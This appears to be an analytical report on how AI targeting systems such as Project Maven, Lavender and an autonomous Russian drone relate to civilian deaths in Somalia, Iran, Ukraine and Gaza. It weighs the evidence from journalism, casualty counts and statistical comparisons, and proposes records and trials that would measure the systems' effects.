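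Project Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. In *Maven's dawn*, an article for the conflict-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) writes that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. The Intercept published the same account as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, so the two articles are a single source, and both cite Manson as the source for Maven's role. Neither explains what else the commander knew about the vehicle before ordering the attack.

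The attack and its victims are well documented, but the claim that Maven detected the vehicle comes from one journalist's reporting. It is reasonable to infer that the men would have been left alone without the software, because people had missed the vehicle, but someone might have noticed it a minute later.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error came afterward, when someone had to decide whether the people in it were hostile. Because of the detection, the commander had to make a decision he would not otherwise have faced, during a raid in which an armed vehicle could have threatened his troops.

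Detection software can increase wrongful engagements without making any mistakes. Suppose that over many raids it reveals 100 vehicles that people would have missed, and 15 of them carry fighters. A commander who considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a wrongful engagement will attack any vehicle with more than a 10 per cent chance of carrying fighters. If he has no other evidence, he will attack all 100. By his weighting, the 15 averted threats outweigh the 85 wrongful engagements. But the harm has shifted from his troops to the people in 85 vehicles who were previously in no danger.

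### Minab: the strike and its victims

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites eight munitions experts who examined a video and thought it showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The United States has Tomahawks, and Iran and Israel do not. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) quotes an American official who said a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault.

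The most careful casualty count comes from Airwars, which spent months identifying victims from public information. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the group has named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Figures from Iranian state media are higher and vary with the outlet quoting them. The Associated Press gives 168 dead and the Washington Post at least 175, while Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 children and 14 adults. Cohen probably mistakes the total for the number of children.

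### How a school stayed listed as a base

The school building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post examined satellite images showing that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Amnesty International, quoted by Military Times, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and the school had a website and social media accounts.

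American records did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

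In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the building had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the people who developed targets never saw it. An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike. According to The Decoder, staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, also wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", but his letter draws on the press reports and so doesn't independently confirm them.

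The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and places of worship, and one of them should have protected the school. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped work on updating it.

A target list can become dangerous through age alone, even if no sensor fails. When a radar loses an aircraft behind a mountain, the operator knows that the old label may no longer apply. A building stays at the same coordinates, so its label can remain in a database for years without prompting anyone to check it. At a hypothetical rate of one military site in 200 passing to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five wrong entries after a year and 49 after ten. Ten years is a realistic age, since The Decoder reports that some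 American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

### What the Maven Smart System did in Iran

In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compared the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to Google Earth with a white dot for each object of interest. In the Iran campaign, the system also included Anthropic's language model Claude.

Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times reported that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 5,500 by 11 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, publicly confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name Maven. He said that humans always made the final decision.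 Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her own reporting identified Maven, but cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason the United States hit so many targets so fast.

None of this shows that Maven labelled the school as a base. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts can be true, because Maven can rank and recommend an entry that people added years earlier. Maven most likely passed on a wrong label that it had not produced.

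### "Humans, not AI" and the later inquiry

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March by the news site Semafor, blamed human error rather than the software, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed target that planners had chosen in advance.

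In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased findings of the Pentagon's own inquiry. According to The New Indian Express's account of that story, officials familiar with the inquiry listed outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. A later Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, refers to "over-reliance on artificial intelligence".

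The September account deserves more weight because its sources knew the results of an investigation that had interviewed those involved. But it doesn't rank the causes, and "reliance" could mean many things. Its most specific detail is that some personnel expected Maven to identify inconsistent or outdated intelligence. If so, relying on the absence of a warning was an error of omission. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, since users may have depended on a check that nobody had built.

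The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources mostly explain who created the wrong label, and Bloomberg's also explain why nobody removed it. People seem to have caused the labeling error. AI may have contributed to the failure to correct it, but outsiders can't tell how much until the Pentagon publishes its report.

### Whether a machine would have caught the error

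Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Normally, a reviewer who notices something odd in the last day or two before a strike can ask for a computer to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this. If the comparison is run only when a reviewer is suspicious, it can't catch errors in targets that nobody questions.

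Running the comparison on every target would solve that problem, but the result would depend on which images the software compared. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then, the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already there. Comparing a 2019 image with one from February 2026 might have shown little except walls that went up around a neighbouring clinic in 2022. Detecting the building's change would have required an image from before 2015, when it was still part of the base. "Outdated imagery" therefore seems an incomplete explanation, because an analyst in 2019 could already see that the building had changed.

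Software that finds a change can't determine what it means, either. A new wall and gate could belong to a school, an office or a barracks, so a person would have to look. Suppose a force compares images for 1,000 targets, five of which have become civilian. If the software flags 90 per cent of those five and also flags 30 per cent of the others because of ordinary building work, analysts would receive about 303 flags, only four or five of which would be for sites that have become civilian. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take about 100 hours, or ten hours for each of ten analysts. There would have been time for that even in the days before the war.

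Searching public sources might have worked better, because a map or business listing can include the school's name. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have proposed automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The New Indian Express reports that since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. Software could therefore plausibly have caught the error, though nobody has published a test of the new features.

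A warning also has to change what commanders do. According to CNN's sources, the target databases included warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of the sources told Cohen that the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated. An alert that the school building had a play area and its own gate would have been more likely to influence commanders than another notice that a file was old.

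### Whether speed removed the check

Bloomberg's sources said that the sudden collapse of talks with Iran forced staff to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets in days. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again. A member of Central Command's civilian-harm team might have questioned the school as a target, but the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the site.

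In remarks replayed by Democracy Now!, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the work per target would have fallen from at least 52 hours to less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the figures don't match his claim that it made people 50 times more productive. But even a 50-fold gain would reduce 52 hours to about one. If a force uses all the time it saves to plan more targets, its planners lose the hours of slow work in which they might have noticed a playground.

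Slow reviews failed too, which is the main evidence against blaming speed. The school had its own wall for about a decade, and staff revalidated the target in peacetime, when they had time to look. The reviewers in February included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. More time would not have helped people who were rereading the same wrong entry. They needed an independent source, such as a fresh image or the 2019 note. An expert interviewed by The Intercept (2026) similarly said that proper practice is to corroborate a target with other intelligence and examine it as close to real time as possible.

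Speed therefore probably removed the last good chance to catch the error, but did not cause it. How much AI contributed to that speed is less certain. Commanders chose the size of the opening attack, and the breakdown of talks set the date. Without software to organise the work, commanders might have attacked fewer targets on the first day, or approved the same number with even less information about each.

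Commanders could also have postponed strikes on doubtful targets. A building can't move or attack, so delaying a strike on it is usually far less dangerous than letting an incoming aircraft through. Surprise matters on the first day of a war, but commanders could have postponed the 50 least certain of 1,000 targets and still struck the other 95 per cent on schedule.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to the legal scholar Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission similarly found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the strike therefore probably amounted to a war crime. The reviewers reportedly had no doubts that would have triggered the treaty presumption of civilian use, although the warnings that their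 data was old gave them reason to doubt.

### Zaporizhzhia: a drone trained to find propane tanks

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that no operator was guiding the drone.

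According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and the software was to choose the exact target at the end of the flight. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded nearby. Moffett writes that the three victims were running for shelter.

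The deaths and their location are established, but the evidence that the drone was autonomous is indirect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the main evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Molniya drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and contained small Nvidia computers of a kind used for machine vision. Experts who read the unencrypted data on a computer found images of the terrain and code showing which objects the software was trained to attack.

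The missing antennas are weak evidence by themselves because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can fly a fixed route without an operator. The code is much stronger evidence, but only one side in the war has described it. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If the findings are confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, according to Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

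None of the accounts establishes whether the software had recognised a propane tank when the drone hit the building. It may have found one and steered towards it without allowing for the wall, or it may still have been following its programmed course. Either way, the immediate failure seems to have been in navigation, and nothing suggests that the software mistook the victims for propane tanks.

The people who chose fuel containers as a target category, and sent the drones into a city to look for them, made the identification decision before the drones took off. That decision would have been a failure even if the drone had flown perfectly. Some fuel stores supply military vehicles and may be lawful targets, but a camera can't tell those from the tanks at an ordinary petrol station. A classifier that recognised every fuel tank correctly would send drones to civilian stations more reliably.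 Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

An operator watching the drone's video might have seen the building or the people and turned the drone away, but may not have, since the operators had chosen a petrol station as the destination. Without an operator, nobody could turn it away. On the more common kind of drone, a person picks the target and the software only holds the aim during the final approach, so somebody has at least looked at the object before the attack. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

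## Civilian harm across many strikes, before and after AI

Studying a single strike can show how an error happened, but not how often such errors happen or whether they have become rarer. Measuring that requires records of strikes that harmed no civilians as well as those that did. Monitors have kept such records for American strikes in Somalia, including the years before and after Project Maven's software arrived.

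### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting as relayed by Shabibi. By then, the United States had been attacking insurgents in Somalia, chiefly al-Shabaab, for more than a decade. Engineers had trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

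Shabibi's article for Airwars and The Intercept compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary based on the article rather than Airwars' underlying records, gives the counts below. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* also quotes the article's figure of at least 79 deaths. The deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from the counts.

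| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher rate, which rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. Deaths per harmful strike stayed about the same or fell slightly.

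The evidence that the average strike became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about a quarter in the risk per strike to nearly a tripling.

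The figures therefore contain no evidence that strikes became safer for civilians, and they make a large improvement unlikely. The Somali record offers no support for a Palantir spokesperson's claim to the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

### What else changed in 2017

The record doesn't show that Maven caused the rise either. In the spring of 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation reports that US Africa Command could now attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, while before, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, approval also moved down the chain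 of command and the military used more private contractors.

Any of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the risk in each. An insider quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* said crews in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, or "wickets", before attacking. He said the requirements were lower in Africa, and he never worked out what they were in Somalia. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military attack targets more rapidly. Faster attacks were also one of Maven's aims, so we can't use the campaign's speed to separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules.

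The timing suggests that the rules mattered a good deal, because the surge in strikes began before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Nearly all of that year had passed before Maven could have contributed. Two of the cases of civilian deaths in Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) date from October and November 2017.

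Strike counts from later years fit the same pattern. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Somalia under Obama, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second. Maven's software improved and spread while Biden was president, yet the number of strikes fell by about three quarters. Presidents and commanders seem to have decided how many targets the military attacked, though the software may have increased the number it could attack.

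Because the rules changed about eight months before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. A better analysis would use three periods: before the rule change, between the rule change and Maven, and after Maven. If the risk per strike rose in the spring of 2017 and then stayed level, Maven would be an unlikely cause. If the risk jumped only after December, Maven would be a more likely cause, though other things could have changed that winter.

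### Strikes with and without the software

Even comparing three periods would leave a larger gap in the evidence, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. The software arrived in December 2017, but it may have contributed to few attacks in its first months.

Airwars recorded civilian harm in 31 of the 153 later strikes, but those totals are consistent with either a lower or a higher rate of harm in strikes that Maven assisted. Suppose Maven contributed to 50 of the 153. If five of those 50 harmed civilians (10 per cent), then 26 of the other 103 did (25 per cent), and Maven would appear to reduce harm. If 20 of the 50 harmed civilians (40 per cent), then 11 of the other 103 did (11 per cent), and Maven would appear to increase it.

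Knowing which strikes used the software would not be enough to judge its effect on civilian harm if commanders used it for different kinds of attack. An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that attacks at night or in the early morning caused especially heavy civilian losses. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon official, explained that a target is easier to find at home at those hours, but his family is also more likely to be there. If crews used Maven mainly on night raids, assisted strikes would harm more civilians than unassisted ones even if the software made each raid safer.

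Researchers normally deal with changes like the new rules by finding a comparison group that went through them without the new technology. The estimate is then

effect of AI = change in harm rate with AI − change in harm rate without AI

In Somalia, the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 6 percentage points. If it rose by 8 points over the same years in a similar campaign under similar rules but without Maven, the formula would give Maven's effect as a 2-point reduction. If it rose by only 2 points there, Maven would appear to have added 4 points. Yemen might work as the comparison, since American strikes surged there too, but only if the Pentagon disclosed whether crews used Maven there and the share would otherwise have followed the same trend in both campaigns.

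### How far the counts can be trusted

Airwars relies heavily on local Somali media, social media posts, photographs, video and official statements. When it took over the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's Somalia records in 2019, it spent nine months reviewing them and added hundreds of local sources. Airwars reports that the estimated civilian toll since 2007 then rose from 10–58 deaths to 71–139. The review also paid more attention to US ground operations and used newly released official records, which raised the number of declared US actions by 40 per cent. Airwars reviewed the older years too, but there are probably more local posts and videos for 2019 than for 2016, which would make the later period look worse.

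Different standards of evidence also produce very different totals.

| Source and period | Civilians killed |
| --- | --- |
| US military, since 2007 | 5 |
| Airwars, better-supported incidents, since 2007 | 91–167 |
| Airwars, all local allegations, since 2007 | 244–407 |
| Amnesty International, 2017 to July 2020 | 21 |

The first three rows come from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* and the last from Common Dreams (2020). The minimum deaths in the before-and-after comparison total 104 in four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the entire campaign. The comparison therefore probably uses looser criteria or revised data, and stricter criteria might change the ratio between the two periods. Amnesty found deaths or injuries in nine of 189 strikes. That is about one in 21, far below one in five, perhaps because Amnesty could investigate only some of the strikes.

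Attributing a strike to the right air force is also difficult. Horn Diplomat describes a United Nations analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of which were "US supported". That period covers most of the "before" window, in which Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States. For the later window, the US military told Airwars that it had no part in 21 alleged events in 2019. *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset drawn from Airwars' records, lists 329 likely American strikes, of which Africa Command claimed 245. Researchers could test the comparison by repeating it with only the strikes that Africa Command claimed.

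Official denials are not a reliable way to correct reports of civilian deaths. After a strike on 1 April 2018, the military said it had killed no civilians. A year later, it acknowledged two civilian deaths and blamed a reporting error.

### Misidentification and bystander deaths

Before-and-after totals also combine two different failures. A strike can kill civilians because the attackers mistook them for fighters, or because they were near a real target. A better classifier might prevent some of the mistaken identifications, but it would do little to protect a family next door to a correctly identified fighter.

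*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) distinguishes civilians killed near valid targets from civilians mistaken for targets. The Center for Naval Analyses, where Lewis and Ilachinski worked, first reconstructed friendly-fire incidents and later applied the same method to civilian harm, eventually covering about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, the supposed target was itself civilian, whereas commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were close to valid targets. Precautions introduced between 2006 and 2008 failed partly because they rested on that assumption, and more precise weapons do not protect civilians who are mistaken for targets.

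Some people were misidentified because of how they looked or behaved, such as a driver who failed to slow down at a checkpoint. American troops used green lasers to warn drivers, and some drivers took green as a signal to proceed. In other cases, which Lewis and Ilachinski call *misassociation*, the attackers had correct information about a real enemy but attached it to the wrong people. A drone crew following a fighter's car through traffic might switch to a different car by mistake, or a crew taking over a target from another crew might look at the wrong place. A more accurate classifier at the start would not have helped in these cases, because the original label was right.

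The review also describes precautions that moved harm from one group to another. Gunners were taught to aim their first artillery rounds beyond the target and then correct towards it, which protects friendly troops but endangers civilians on the far side. In Afghanistan, forces stopped firing warning shots after a few of them hurt civilians. Troops then had fewer ways to warn people who came too close, and total civilian harm increased.

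### Software meant to prevent civilian harm

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four uses of AI as starting points:

| Proposed software | Failure it addresses | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert when someone enters the target area | Bystanders noticed too late | Little time to abort or steer the weapon away |
| Comparison of the planning image with a recent one | Bystanders missing from the original estimate | Many changes have nothing to do with civilians |
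| Alert that a tracked vehicle has been swapped | Misassociation | Similar vehicles are hard to tell apart |
| Recognition of symbols such as the red cross | Protected sites taken for targets | Infrared images obscure colour, and an enemy can misuse a symbol |

The entry alert addresses drone operators' habit of zooming in just before an attack, which keeps them from seeing people approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan partly solved this without AI by switching to a wider view before deciding. A fair test of the software should compare it with that practice as well as with doing nothing.

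Only the swap and symbol alerts deal directly with mistaken identity, and neither would help when a crew correctly follows a civilian whose behaviour looks hostile. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew had time to move to another angle, saw that the two were children, and held fire. A classifier could have prompted the crew to look again, but the evidence came from the new angle.

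The review doesn't establish how many deaths these tools would prevent. It covers incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it can't show how often the tools would raise alerts during the far larger number of harmless operations. It reports that Australian forces found symbol recognition useful in field experiments, but gives no error rates. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking to field equipment specifically to protect civilians. Palantir later added features to Maven that check for reasons to disqualify a target. These are progress toward such equipment, but no tests of them have been published.

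### Lavender and an error rate accepted in advance

Yuval Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. Commanders accepted that error rate, and the army approved wide use of the lists. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

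If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That figure is uncertain. The officers said the cut-off score changed during the war, and a lower cut-off adds more doubtful names. Even at a fixed cut-off, 90 per cent is an average, so people just above it were more likely to be wrongly marked than those with the highest scores. If the staff who checked the sample relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would have missed any errors in that intelligence. Abraham's sources said likely mistakes included police and civil defence workers who communicated much as militants did, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

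The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the officers disagree most sharply about how officers used Lavender's output, which outsiders can't check without the records. Several officers gave detailed accounts, but they did so anonymously. The military did not give an error rate of its own in its denial.

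Identification errors may also have caused only a small part of the harm. According to Abraham's sources, commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant. If 100 attacks each killed the marked man and three civilian bystanders, and 10 per cent of the marked men were misidentified, the dead would include ten misidentified men and 300 bystanders. Catching half of those errors and cancelling the five attacks would save 20 civilians, while reducing the average number of bystanders killed from three to two would save 100.

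Later reporting supports the claim that the limits were loose. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. As in Somalia, looser rules therefore coincided with new software. By the end of November 2023, more than 15,000 Palestinians had been killed, according to figures cited by the United Nations and repeated in *La mort par algorithme* (Moffett, 2026). That total can't show how many died because of a wrong label, a permissive limit on bystander deaths or the sheer number of attacks.

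### Records needed for a proper comparison

From late 2008, the international force in Afghanistan tracked civilian casualties by date, place, unit and type of operation. Analysts also calculated, where they could, the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 they noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation and warned headquarters. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that such a rate also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

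To compare strikes with and without AI, researchers would need those details for each strike, along with whether software detected, identified or ranked the target, which version it was, what label and score it gave, what the operator decided, which rules applied, and what investigators later found. They would also need the cases in which crews held fire, including any in which enemies got away. Without those cases, they couldn't tell whether a lower rate of civilian harm came with more missed threats.

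The fairest way to collect this data would be to introduce the software to units in stages, in random order. Units still waiting for it would serve as the comparison group, operating under the same rules. Researchers would need about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. For a fall from 20 to 15 per cent, they would need about 900 of each. The Somali comparison includes 217 strikes in total.

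An easier test could use recorded drone video of people whom investigators have since identified. Analysts would judge the same recordings with and without the software, and researchers would count both kinds of error. This would measure identification accuracy without waiting for new casualties, but it couldn't show whether commanders respond to better software by attacking more often.

The Pentagon could publish totals for AI-assisted and unassisted strikes without identifying any single operation, but its recent disclosures contain much less. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that Africa Command acknowledged 106 strikes in the country between January and early December 2026 but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. In its annual report to Congress, the Pentagon did accept responsibility for killing 153 civilians in three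 incidents in Yemen in 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the group had referred all three incidents to the military and had documented at least 30 incidents and 224 deaths in that campaign.
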